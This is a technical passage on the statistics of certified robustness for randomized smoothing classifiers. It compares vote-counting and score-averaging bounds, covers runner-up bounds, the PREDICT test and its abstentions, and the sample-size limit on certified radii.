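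Drawing W several times and keeping the best result invalidates the confidence bound. In the two-sample example with p = 0.5, keeping the highest bound from ten draws of W raises the failure probability from 5 to 22 per cent. Picking among repeated runs of ordinary CERTIFY is just as invalid, but each attempt takes another 100,000 runs of the network, whereas a new W takes none. One safeguard is to fix the random seed for W before counting the votes and to publish it with the certificate.

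### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

A network's last step is usually a softmax, which gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with all scores adding up to 1. Counting votes discards these scores. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that a vote cast with 51 per cent confidence counts the same as one cast with 99 per cent.

The alternative is to average the scores over the noisy copies and return the class with the highest average. This defines a different smoothed classifier, which may disagree with g on some inputs. *MACER* (2020) proves that the radius formula still holds when the true mean score of the top class replaces p_A. However, Clopper–Pearson no longer applies, because a sum of scores does not follow a binomial distribution. Lecuyer and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality for their averaged scores, and *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures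 to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) does the same for softmax averages.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the main advantage of scores, which is their lower variance. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean p has variance at most p(1 − p), and it reaches that maximum only if it is always 0 or 1. So if the mean score equals the vote share, the scores have lower variance than the votes unless every score is 0 or 1.

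Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, bound the variance using the network's sensitivity to its input. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, the bound is 0.01. Finding L for a real network is intractable, so they use the empirical Bernstein bound, which relies on the variance observed in the sample instead of L.

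Betting bounds, the subject of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's paper, are usually tighter. For each candidate mean m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every score X that it will exceed m. Each round multiplies the money by

1 + λ(X − m)

where the gambler sets the stake λ before seeing X and keeps it small enough never to go into debt. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method discards every m at which the gambler gets that rich, and the lower bound is the smallest m left. The bound stays valid after every sample, which also makes early stopping possible. It has no closed form, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, so a computer has to search for it.

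An example with two classes shows what scores can save. Suppose f gives "cat" a score of 0.48 on 400 of 1,000 noisy copies and 0.68 on the other 600. The vote share is 0.6, and so is the mean score. With exact knowledge, either one would certify a radius of 0.127 at σ = 0.5. But the variance is 0.24 for the votes and 0.0096 for the scores. At α = 0.001, the bounds and radii are as follows:

| Method | Lower bound | Radius |
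|---|---|---|
| Votes, Clopper–Pearson | 0.551 | 0.064 |
| Scores, empirical Bernstein | 0.570 | 0.088 |
| Scores, betting with λ = 1.2 | 0.588 | 0.112 |

Counting votes would take about 2,600 samples to match the Bernstein bound and about 17,000 to match the betting bound. The stake of 1.2 suits this variance, and a user could choose it using the selection sample.

The result reverses for a confident classifier, where votes certify a larger radius than averaged scores. Suppose "cat" gets a score of around 0.9 on every copy, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Every vote then goes to "cat", and 1,000 votes certify a radius of 1.23. The averaged scores certify only 0.58 with the empirical Bernstein bound, and more samples could not raise this above 0.64, the radius for a mean score of 0.9.

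Averaging scores therefore needs fewer samples than counting votes when the mean score is close to the vote share or above it, which tends to happen when the class loses narrowly on some noisy copies and wins clearly on others. Delattre and colleagues illustrate the variance problem with scores spread narrowly and evenly around one half, so that each vote is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Converting these scores to votes raises the variance sharply, but neither method could certify anything in this example because both means are one half.

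Users can move between the two methods by dividing the network's raw outputs by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A low temperature pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so they behave like votes. This raises the mean for a confident classifier, but also the variance. Delattre and colleagues try 50 temperatures and three ways of computing scores on a small first sample, keep the combination with the largest radius for that input, and then certify with fresh noise.

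They compared this with vote counting and Clopper–Pearson on a strong existing model that removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples for both methods, certified accuracy rose from 58.3 to 60.2 per cent at radius 0.5 and from 29.9 to 32.4 per cent at radius 1. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, it rose from 51.6 to 53.9 per cent at radius 1 and did not change at radius 1.5.

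*MACER* reports the opposite. In its experiments on nine CIFAR-10 models, votes with Clopper–Pearson gave consistently larger radii than scores with empirical Bernstein, at every temperature tried. A gap remained even when the temperature was so low that the scores were practically votes. Only the bound differs at that point, so the remaining gap measures how much radius is lost by using empirical Bernstein instead of Clopper–Pearson.

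The two results are compatible because the methods differ in more than the bound. *MACER* fixes the temperature for each comparison and uses the simple radius formula, while Delattre and colleagues tune the scores for each input and also bound the runner-up's score, so their gains cannot be attributed to averaging alone. The tuning also weakens the certificate, which covers the smoothed classifier only with the chosen temperature held fixed. On a perturbed input, the procedure would choose again and might choose a different temperature, for which nothing has been proved.

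Neither experiment tested betting bounds, which would remove much of the disadvantage that *MACER* found. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) proposes these bounds for smoothed scores, but its reported gains are weak evidence because it misstates the empirical Bernstein inequality used for comparison, writing ln(1/α) instead of ln(2/α).

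## Bounding the runner-up class as well

With L as its lower bound on the top class's probability, CERTIFY uses 1 − L in place of p_B, as if a single rival took every vote that the top class did not get. If one rival really does take them all, this costs nothing. Otherwise, even with exact probabilities, the radius falls short of the two-probability formula by

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

At σ = 0.5, with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the simple formula certifies a radius of 0.13 and the two-probability formula certifies 0.38. When p_A is below one half, the simple formula cannot certify any radius.

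### A top class with less than half the votes

Suppose f returns "cat" for 45 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph, and each of eleven other classes for 5 per cent. The smoothed classifier's answer is "cat", which is nine times as likely as any other class. CERTIFY still abstains, however many samples it draws, because it estimates only p_A, and if p_A is 0.45, a single other class could have the remaining 0.55.

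With both probabilities known and σ = 0.5, the radius is

0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) = 0.25 × (−0.126 + 1.645) = 0.38

In the worst case, a perturbation of that length lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.19 and raises one rival's to the same value. Under any shorter perturbation, "cat" is still the most likely class, although it never has a majority.

### Two bounds from one sample

To certify such an input, a user needs a lower bound L on p_A and an upper bound U on p_B that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The simplest way is to compute each bound with failure probability α/2, so that the two failure probabilities add up to α. This Bonferroni correction does not require the bounds to be independent, which matters here because a vote for "cat" cannot also count for another class.

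The upper bound is the mirror image of the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. For a rival with k votes, U solves

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = α/2

and equals the (1 − α/2)-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The procedure returns the guessed class with radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)) if L is greater than U, and otherwise abstains. In the example, if 100,000 samples give 45,000 votes to "cat" and 5,000 to each rival, L is 0.4448, U is 0.0523 and the radius is 0.371. Sampling error costs only 0.009 of the exact radius.

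A selection sample of 100 copies cannot show which of several rival classes with similar probabilities is the runner-up. If the wrong one is chosen, the upper bound on its probability may lie below p_B, which would make the radius too large. Voráček solves this by bounding the probability of whichever rival gets the most votes in the estimation sample.

Choosing the runner-up after seeing its votes is safe, unlike choosing the top class that way, because it biases the upper bound upward. Let B be the true runner-up. B is fixed, though unknown, so an upper bound computed from its votes is below p_B with probability at most α/2. The most-voted rival has at least as many votes as B, and the upper bound rises with the count, so the rival's bound is at least as high as B's. It can therefore be below p_B only when B's bound is too, whatever the number of rivals.

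The top class does have to be chosen beforehand, using a separate selection sample. If that sample picks the wrong class, the true top class is among the rivals. Whenever both bounds hold, U is then at least L, so the procedure abstains.

If L is valid, p_B is at most 1 − L, so the procedure can replace U with 1 − L whenever 1 − L is smaller. Adding the second bound then reduces the certified radius by at most the amount lost from computing L at α/2 instead of α, which is negligible in the earlier example with 99,000 votes for "cat".

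### Testing for the runner-up, and tuning the split

Other researchers compute the second bound differently. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) enlarge the selection sample to 1,000 copies and test whether the second most common class is significantly ahead of the third. If it is, they bound that class and the top class at α/2 each, using 100,000 fresh copies. Otherwise, they use 1 − L as the runner-up's upper bound. The test identified a runner-up for only about 30 per cent of inputs.

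The proof of the guarantee counts only the α spent on the final bounds. The test can also select the wrong runner-up, with probability up to α. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, the procedure falls back to a single bound at the full α, and making that choice after seeing the counts can add another α/2. Together, these errors raise the provable bound on the failure probability from α to 2.5α. Bounding the rival class with the most votes needs no test, so it also covers the 70 per cent of inputs for which the test found no runner-up.

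Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, divide α unevenly. Their algorithm, T-CERTIFY, tries ten splits, from a tenth of α on the top class to all of it, and keeps the one that gives the largest radius. Each split is valid by itself, but the algorithm chooses among them after seeing the votes. The lower bound can then fail with probability up to α and the upper bound with probability up to 0.9α, so the provable limit on the total failure probability is 1.9α. Fixing the split in advance removes the problem and seems to have little downside, since Voráček found that the division of α had no significant effect. T-CERTIFY still requires L to exceed one half, so it would abstain on the photograph with 45 per cent "cat".

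### Bounds on every class at once

A more cautious approach is to bound all c classes simultaneously. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each class at α/c, with a lower bound for the class being certified and upper bounds for the rest. It certifies that a class stays among the k most likely, which can depend on several rivals together, so more than one upper bound is useful. For k = 1, the extra bounds are unnecessary if the class is fixed in advance.

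Statisticians also have intervals designed for multinomial counts. Goodman's method, from 1965, keeps for each class every probability p that satisfies

(k/n − p)² ≤ χ² p(1 − p)/n

where k is the number of votes for the class and χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds with probability α/c. With ten classes and α = 0.001, χ² is about 15.1. Cullen and colleagues cite these intervals when they state the two-probability radius.

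Goodman's intervals use a normal approximation, so their failure probability can exceed α. Jia and colleagues object that the approximation requires an expected count of at least five for every class, which often fails on ImageNet, where some of the 1,000 classes get almost no votes. They also reject a 1995 method by Sison and Glaz, which Li, Wang and colleagues had used for smoothing in 2018, because its confidence level can fall slightly below 1 − α. On the most robust inputs, Goodman's intervals also do not certify a larger radius than Clopper–Pearson bounds. If all 10,000 votes go to one of ten classes and σ is 0.5, Goodman's intervals certify a radius of 1.48, while Clopper–Pearson bounds at α/10 certify 1.56.

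### Class partitioning

Dividing α by 1,000 makes every bound looser. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre and colleagues reduce the divisor by grouping classes before they compute any bounds. Their class partitioning method works as follows:

1. Draw a selection sample. The class with the most votes is the guess, and the class with the second most gets a bucket of its own.
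2. Put all the other classes in one shared bucket.
3. While the shared bucket has more votes than the second class, take out its largest class and give that class its own bucket.
4. Draw the estimation sample and count the votes in each bucket. Compute a lower bound for the guessed class and an upper bound for every other bucket, each at α/c*, where c* is the number of buckets including the guessed class.
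5. Use the largest of the upper bounds as the bound on p_B.

Suppose the selection sample gives 45 votes to "cat", 20 to "fox", 15 to "dog" and 20 to many small classes. The shared bucket starts with 35 votes, more than "fox" has, so "dog" moves to its own bucket. That leaves 20 votes in the shared bucket, and the grouping stops. With four buckets, each bound gets α/4 instead of α/1,000. The shared bucket is safe because its total probability is at least that of any class inside it. On ImageNet, Delattre and colleagues usually got three to five buckets.

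The table compares the methods for 10,000 samples, 1,000 classes, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. In the first column of radii, the votes divide in the same proportions as in this selection sample. In the second, "fox" gets every vote that "cat" does not.

| Method | 4,500 votes for "cat" | 9,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, one bound at α | abstains | 0.614 | 1.599 |
| "Cat" and most-voted rival, α/2 each | 0.157 | 0.613 | 1.585 |
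| Class partitioning | 0.156 | 0.612 | 1.578 |
| All classes, α/1,000 each | 0.147 | 0.600 | 1.497 |

Partitioning recovers most of what the correction for 1,000 classes loses, but splitting α in two does slightly better in every column. Splitting does better for any set of votes. Every rival belongs to some bucket, so the fullest bucket has at least as many votes as the most-voted rival, and partitioning bounds that bucket's share of the votes using a smaller share of α.

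Delattre and colleagues would not accept the comparison, because they consider Voráček's α/2 split invalid and offer a counterexample based on a multinomial distribution. They are right when the top class is picked from the same intervals that supply its bound, as in their general analysis. With ten equally likely classes, any of the ten may come out on top by luck, so the chance that the top class's lower bound is too high can approach ten times α/2. The objection does not apply when a separate selection sample fixes the top class, as in class partitioning itself. Voráček's argument is then sound, and there seems to be no reason to partition the classes when certifying a single top class.

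Delattre and colleagues report the gains from partitioning as curves, without a table of differences, so the gains are hard to quantify. They tested 500 ImageNet images with σ from 0.25 to 1 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with σ from 0.12 to 1, drawing 10,000 estimation samples for each. Partitioning roughly matched the simple formula where the votes were concentrated and the all-class correction where they were spread out, and it did better than both in between. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, as expected, because the all-class correction divides α by 1,000 there and by 10 on CIFAR-10.

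### When the second bound pays

The clearest measurement comes from Voráček, who certified CIFAR-10 images with a 110-layer network at σ = 1. The simple formula gave an average certified radius of 0.50, with misclassified inputs and abstentions counted as zero. Bounding the runner-up class as well raised the average by 22 per cent, to 0.61, with no extra runs of the network.

This gain depends on the votes being spread across several classes. Heavy noise tends to spread them because it lowers p_A and makes the image resemble several classes at once. Feng and colleagues also found that the advantage of separate bounds grew with σ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Däubener and colleagues, who used σ between 0.25 and 0.5, report only minor improvements. A large number of classes also helps, since the votes lost by the top class can be divided among more of them. With only two classes, p_B is exactly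 1 − p_A, so a separate bound on p_B cannot improve the result.

Jia and colleagues compared the two methods for the three most likely classes and found that bounding every class certified more inputs at small radii, while the simple formula certified more at large ones. They explain that 1 − L is already a good estimate of p_B when p_A is high, but this is true only if one rival gets most of the remaining votes. Suppose "cat" gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes and ten rivals get 100 each. Using two bounds then raises the radius from 1.145 to 1.32, because Φ⁻¹ is as steep near 0 as it is near 1. For a unanimous vote, the simple formula always gives the larger radius, because a rival with no votes has an upper bound of exactly 1 − L and splitting α only lowers L.

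Cohen and colleagues chose the simple formula because they had seen the leftover votes go mostly to a single runner-up. Däubener and colleagues question this because they found more classes among 1,000 noisy copies than Cohen and colleagues reported for 100. But a larger sample will include more of the rare classes anyway, and a few votes for them do not change p_B much. How the leftover votes are split matters more than how many classes receive one, and the split depends on the network and the noise.

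Most published evaluations still use the simple formula, and convention probably explains much of this. Voráček describes 1 − p_A as the common choice and uses it in his main experiments, even though his appendix shows how much certified radius it loses. Using the same certificate also makes a new training method easier to compare with earlier results, since switching to two bounds at σ = 1 could give a much larger average radius for an unchanged network. The simple formula is also harder to get wrong because it needs only one bound on one class, which can use all of α, whereas several two-bound procedures allow a higher error probability than the α they state.

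## Prediction, hypothesis testing and abstention

Often a user only wants to know which class g returns and has no need of a radius. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure for this, called PREDICT. It gets by with far fewer samples than CERTIFY because it only has to establish which class is on top, not how large that class's probability is. It works as follows:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
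2. Let n_A be the number of votes for the most common class and n_B the number for the second most common.
3. Compute the two-sided p-value of n_A heads in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin. This is the chance that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven, in either direction.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the most common class. Otherwise abstain.

By Proposition 1 of the same paper, PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. PREDICT uses the same votes to choose the class and to test it, with no separate selection sample.

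Suppose the votes on 100 noisy copies split between "cat" and "fox", with α = 0.001. A split of 66 to 34 has a p-value of 0.0018, so PREDICT abstains. At 67 to 33 the p-value is 0.0009, and PREDICT returns the winner. With more copies, a smaller share of the votes is enough, such as 55.3 per cent of 1,000 or 51.7 per cent of 10,000.

### Answers without a majority

PREDICT ignores votes for all classes except the top two. If "cat" gets 40 of 100 votes, "fox" gets 10 and the other 50 are scattered over many classes, PREDICT tests whether a fair coin could plausibly give 40 heads in 50 tosses. The p-value is 0.00002, so it returns "cat". CERTIFY would abstain on these votes, because "cat" has less than half of them.

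At α = 0.001, the top class must lead the runner-up by roughly 3.29 × √(n_A + n_B) votes, so the required lead shrinks when the top two classes hold fewer of the votes. The top class needs 32 votes if the runner-up has 10, and 23 if the runner-up has 5. In an extreme case on ImageNet, "cat" could get 14 votes and 86 other classes one vote each, and PREDICT would still return "cat", because the test uses only the top two counts and a 14-to-1 split has a p-value just under 0.001.

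PREDICT does not divide α among the classes, and a theorem from general statistics justifies this. The test might otherwise seem too lenient, because PREDICT tests whichever class has the highest count, and with 1,000 classes, any of the 999 wrong ones could have the highest count by chance.

### Why testing against the runner-up is enough

Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that a pollster can test whether the leading candidate is truly ahead by comparing only the top two, with no correction for the number of candidates or for having picked the leader after seeing the result. Their example is a 2016 survey of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had about 276 supporters and Ted Cruz 214, with eleven other options behind them. If the two were really tied, each of their 490 supporters would be equally likely to back either one, and a split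 this uneven has a p-value of 0.006. The pollster can therefore declare Trump the true leader at the 5 per cent level.

Suppose g's answer is "cat" and PREDICT wrongly returns "fox". Then "fox" is significantly ahead of the runner-up, and therefore also of "cat", which has no more votes than the runner-up. A vote that goes to either "cat" or "fox" goes to "fox" with probability at most one half. The chance of such a lead is therefore at most α/2, because the test is two-sided and only one tail favours "fox".

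The α/2 bound covers one rival, but summing it over 999 rivals would give a useless bound. Hung and Fithian avoid the sum by considering each possible winner separately. Only one class can win a given vote, so if PREDICT accepts each wrong class in at most a fraction α of the votes that class wins, the chance of a wrong answer is at most α times the chance that some wrong class wins. This is at most α for any number of classes.

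The same argument explains why the test is two-sided. When "fox" wins the vote, it is always ahead of "cat", so only half of the fair-coin distribution remains possible. A lead that has probability α/2 over all votes therefore has probability α within that half, and a one-sided test at α would let through up to 2α of the votes in it. The two-sided test thus corrects for choosing the winner from the same data, a problem that CERTIFY avoids by using a separate selection sample. Hung and Fithian note that a one-sided test would be enough if the winner came from independent data.

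The winner can be declared the most probable class only if it passes the test against every other class. The proof shows that the runner-up always gives the largest p-value, so passing against the runner-up is enough.

Gupta and Nagel's older method, from 1967, sets one required lead in advance, large enough for the worst case, in which two classes share all the votes. Under that rule, 40 votes to 10 out of 100 would be slightly too small a lead at α = 0.001. Hung and Fithian compared their test with this method for 50 votes and ten candidates, one with 30 per cent support and the others with equal shares of the rest. At an error rate of 5 per cent, their test confirmed the leader about 30 per cent of the time, and the older method did so about 10 per cent of the time.

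The result depends on the counts having a particular symmetry. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five normally distributed measurements. Four are precise and have similar means, while the fifth has a slightly higher mean but a very large variance. When the noisy measurement comes out low, two of the precise ones can be far apart relative to their own noise. In the illustrated case, the p-value for winner against runner-up is 2 × 10⁻⁹, although the winner does not have the highest mean. At α = 0.05, the test is wrong at least 34.4 per cent of the time.

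Vote counts do not have this problem, because two classes with equal probabilities have counts with the same distribution. Averaged softmax scores could have it, since one class's scores may vary much more than another's. PREDICT's test may therefore be unreliable if applied unchanged to the two highest averages.

### The dispute over the theorem

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) disputes two parts of Hung and Fithian's result. The first is their suggestion for making the test more powerful. They argue that, with c classes, the true leader wins at least 1/c of the time, so wrong classes win at most (c − 1)/c of the time, and the user can raise α by a factor of c/(c − 1) without exceeding the intended error rate.

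Sood shows that this is false. Suppose two classes are tied and the others have probability zero. Declaring either one strictly more likely than the rest is then an error, and the ordinary test already makes that error with probability α, the maximum allowed. Hung and Fithian count only half of these errors, because their proof labels one of the tied classes as the best and treats naming it as correct.

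PREDICT never raises α, so this mistake does not affect it. Sood adds that the larger α is valid if the user claims only that the winner is at least as likely as every other class. That is arguably all PREDICT needs, since Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined at an exact tie. But using the larger α would change little. With two classes and 100 copies, the cutoff would drop from 67 votes to 66, and with 1,000 classes α would rise by 0.1% of its value.

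The second objection is more serious for PREDICT. Hung and Fithian claim that the error rate stays within α even when counting only the votes that a wrong class wins, and the proof of Proposition 1 cites this conditional claim. Sood shows that the claim can fail when several groups can tie for first place. In his example, three groups have four trials each, all with success probability one half, and a test of the winner against one particular rival has an error rate above its limit of 0.1.

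Three-way ties can make the two-sided p-value too small, as an example with six votes shows. If "dog" has two votes and each of the other four is equally likely to go to "cat" or "fox", then "fox" gets all four with probability 1/16, and its two-sided p-value against "cat" is 2/16, or 0.125. Doubling 1/16 assumes that "fox" wins half the time. But if "cat" and "fox" get two votes each, all three classes tie, and random tie-breaking picks "fox" only a third of the time. "Fox" therefore wins with probability 7/16, and the chance of a 4–0 result given that it wins is 1/7, or 0.143.

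PREDICT instead compares the top class with the runner-up, which here is "dog", so it tests 4 heads in 6 tosses and gets a p-value of 0.69. In general, when a third class can turn a tie between "cat" and "fox" into a three-way tie, it also becomes the runner-up if "fox" pulls ahead of "cat", and the test against it is stricter. The binomial probabilities show that the stricter test always at least makes up for the lost share of ties. PREDICT also abstains whenever two classes tie for first place, because the p-value is then 1. The published proof therefore needs a repair, but the guarantee of Proposition 1 still holds with the same α.

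### How often PREDICT abstains

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. They approximated g's answer by the class predicted most often across 100,000 noisy copies of each image. PREDICT returned a different class 0% of the time, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
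| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

"Wrong" here means that g misclassifies the image and PREDICT returns g's answer. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4 per cent for 10,000 copies, but the table and the main text give 1 per cent.

Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that g misclassifies. When the sample grew to 10,000 copies, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, of which 4 became correct answers and 7 became wrong ones. So g misclassifies roughly six in ten of the images on which PREDICT first abstained, compared with about three in ten overall. This makes sense because an image that is hard for f to classify under noise is likely to have both a close vote and a wrong winner. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a user loses little accuracy by taking only 100 copies.

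The abstention rate falls by a factor of three or four for every tenfold increase in n. For the same increase, the lead the winner needs, as a share of the votes, falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which fits the abstention results if images near a tie are spread fairly evenly. If that pattern continued, 100,000 copies would leave about 0.4 per cent of images undecided.

CERTIFY tends to abstain more often than PREDICT, according to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). One reason is that CERTIFY needs one class to have a majority under the noise, and if no class has one, drawing more samples does not help. Abstention also depends on the base classifier. For networks trained on perturbations chosen to fool the smoothed classifier, the paper reports a substantially lower certification abstention rate than for Cohen and colleagues' models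 at every radius it compares.

### Forced abstention within the certified radius

These rates are for ordinary images. An attacker can make them much worse by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a perturbation within the certified radius. In the earlier example (p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.5, radius 0.64), if an attacker applied the worst perturbation of length 0.6, PREDICT would return "cat" less than once in 200 attempts with 100 copies each.

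Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class remains more probable than every other class by some margin, but they do not derive this radius. It can be derived from the top class's worst-case probability after a perturbation δ, which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Let q be the probability that the top class needs for PREDICT to return it 99 per cent of the time. The hardest case is a single rival with all the other votes, because that makes the runner-up as strong as possible. With 100 copies the class then needs 67 votes, and it gets at least 67 with probability 0.99 if q = 0.767. Requiring the worst-case probability to be at least q gives

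‖δ‖ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − σΦ⁻¹(q)

The first term is the ordinary certified radius, so requiring reliable answers reduces that radius by σΦ⁻¹(q). The table lists this reduction at α = 0.001. The last column applies it to the example, where the full radius is 0.64.

| Noisy copies | Votes needed | q | Radius lost | Radius left in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.767 | 0.73σ | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 0.589 | 0.22σ | 0.53 |
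| 10,000 | 5,166 | 0.528 | 0.07σ | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 50,521 | 0.509 | 0.02σ | 0.63 |

The loss in radius is close to 7σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many copies. It does not depend on p_A, so it removes a larger proportion of a small certified radius. At 100 copies, any input with a certified radius below 0.73σ has no radius left, and PREDICT may abstain on it more than 1 per cent of the time even without an attack.

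In practice, the user replaces p_A with the lower bound L from CERTIFY. If CERTIFY has certified "cat" at an input and PREDICT later labels a perturbed copy within the radius, PREDICT returns another class with probability at most 2α, because the certificate and the prediction can each be wrong with probability at most α.

Like the ordinary radius, this radius is a worst-case bound, and a real network may keep "cat" well ahead far beyond it. An attacker also has to find the right perturbation by estimating small changes in vote shares from noisy runs of the network. But nobody can rely on the larger margin or the difficulty of the attack without further evidence about f.

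How much a forced abstention matters depends on how the image is then handled. If a person reviews every image on which the classifier abstains, the attacker has only created extra work. If a filter lets these images through, the attacker has succeeded without changing g's answer. A filter that blocks them is safer, but an attacker could then use tiny perturbations to get harmless images blocked. Certified accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a user who relies on PREDICT in an adversarial setting should probably report the smaller radius too.

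### Abstaining when the certified radius is zero

A user who needs a certificate anyway can also use it to determine when to abstain. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) describes the usual process as three rounds of sampling: one to guess the class, one to test the guess, and one to certify it. The paper merges the last two by checking whether the certificate covers a perturbation of length zero, i.e. the unchanged input. For Gaussian noise, this means checking that L is above one half, which is the rule CERTIFY uses.

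Here a single α covers both the class and its radius, since both depend on the same bound, and every input that gets an answer also gets a positive radius. With two classes and 100 estimation samples, the rule needs 66 votes, one fewer than PREDICT, because the class is guessed from separate noise samples. The drawback is again that the rule requires a majority, so it abstains even when the top class clearly leads the runner-up, for example by 40 votes to 10.

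When a model has many outputs, as image segmentation models do, all the bounds must hold simultaneously. For this case, Schuchardt and colleagues recommend Holm's correction, a standard method for multiple tests. It orders the D outputs by their vote counts and computes the first bound at α/D, the next at α/(D − 1), and so on, up to α for the last. This suits the decision to abstain because the threshold of one half is fixed in advance. Fischer and colleagues also used the correction with a fixed threshold.

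However, the correction does not make the bounds jointly valid, and the radii depend on those bounds. If two pixels have top-class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.7, their order almost never changes, so the first bound fails with probability up to α/2 and the second with probability up to α, for a total of up to 1.5α. For 1,000 well-separated outputs, the total could reach about 7.5α. Computing every bound at α/D, which they also mention, is more conservative but keeps the total at or below α.

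### How to score an abstention

An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so how it is counted can change a comparison. If accuracy is measured only on the images that receive an answer, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results give 74 per cent at 100 copies, 71 per cent at 1,000 and 70 per cent at 10,000. Accuracy falls even though the classifier answers more images correctly each time. It is higher with fewer copies only because PREDICT abstains on many of the images that g gets wrong.

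Counting abstentions as errors, the usual convention for certified accuracy, removes this incentive. It also means that CERTIFY can understate g's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues treat certified accuracy at radius zero as the ordinary accuracy of g, but an image that g correctly classifies as "cat" with 40 per cent of the votes counts as an error under this measure. At σ = 0.25 they report 67 per cent by this measure and 69 per cent from PREDICT with 10,000 copies. Understatement by CERTIFY would produce a gap in this direction, but CERTIFY ran on only 500 images, so the gap could also be due to chance if PREDICT ran on others.

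*Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit how much a model's answers reveal about its inputs, treats abstentions differently in certification and in attack experiments. When it measures certified radii, it reports abstentions explicitly, because an uncertified input has no radius and leaving it out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests whether attackers can reconstruct inputs or copy the model, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise, the paper argues, an attack might fail "simply because the model refuses to answer", rather than because of the protection that smoothing gives.

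The same problem arises in tests of robustness. If an attack succeeds only when it produces a wrong class, a classifier that always abstains gets a perfect score. Counting every abstention as a successful attack instead treats a delay as equivalent to a false answer. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and abstained inputs separately, both with and without an attack, lets readers weigh errors and abstentions to suit their own use. The number of noisy copies should be reported too, since the same g can abstain on 12 per cent of images or on 1 per cent depending on that number.

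## How the number of samples limits the certified radius

Suppose f returns "cat" for every image. The smoothed classifier then also returns "cat" for every image, so no perturbation can change its answer. CERTIFY still gives this classifier a finite radius. All 100,000 votes go to "cat", but a class with a probability slightly below 1 could also have won every vote, and the certificate has to allow for that.

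### The radius cap

When all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson equation has a simple solution. A class with probability L wins all n votes with probability Lⁿ, so the lower bound is the L for which Lⁿ = α:

L = α^(1/n)

No other vote count gives a higher bound, so the largest radius that n samples can certify is

radius cap = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The cap depends only on n, α and σ. Neither the quality of f nor the true robustness of g can raise it. At α = 0.001 its values are as follows:

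| Samples n | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Radius cap | Cap at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues describe α^(1/n) as the tightest bound they know of for a unanimous vote, and no fixed rule can improve on it. Suppose a rule reported a bound above q after every unanimous vote. If the true probability were exactly q, the vote would be unanimous with probability qⁿ, and the bound would be too high each time. A valid rule therefore needs qⁿ to be at most α, so q cannot exceed α^(1/n). Exceeding this cap requires more samples or some knowledge of f beyond its votes.

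A single dissenting vote lowers the radius further. It costs 0.07σ with 100,000 samples, and 0.15σ with 100.

### How slowly the cap grows

After a unanimous vote, the lower bound falls short of 1 by about ln(1/α)/n, which is 6.9/n at α = 0.001. Voráček notes that the width of a binomial confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n when almost all the votes agree, but only in proportion to 1/√n when they are well split.

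The radius grows slowly anyway, because of the shape of the normal distribution. The probability that a standard normal number exceeds z falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so a tenfold smaller shortfall moves z only a little. Setting exp(−z²/2) equal to ln(1/α)/n gives the growth rate of the cap in units of σ:

z ≈ √(2 ln(n / ln(1/α)))

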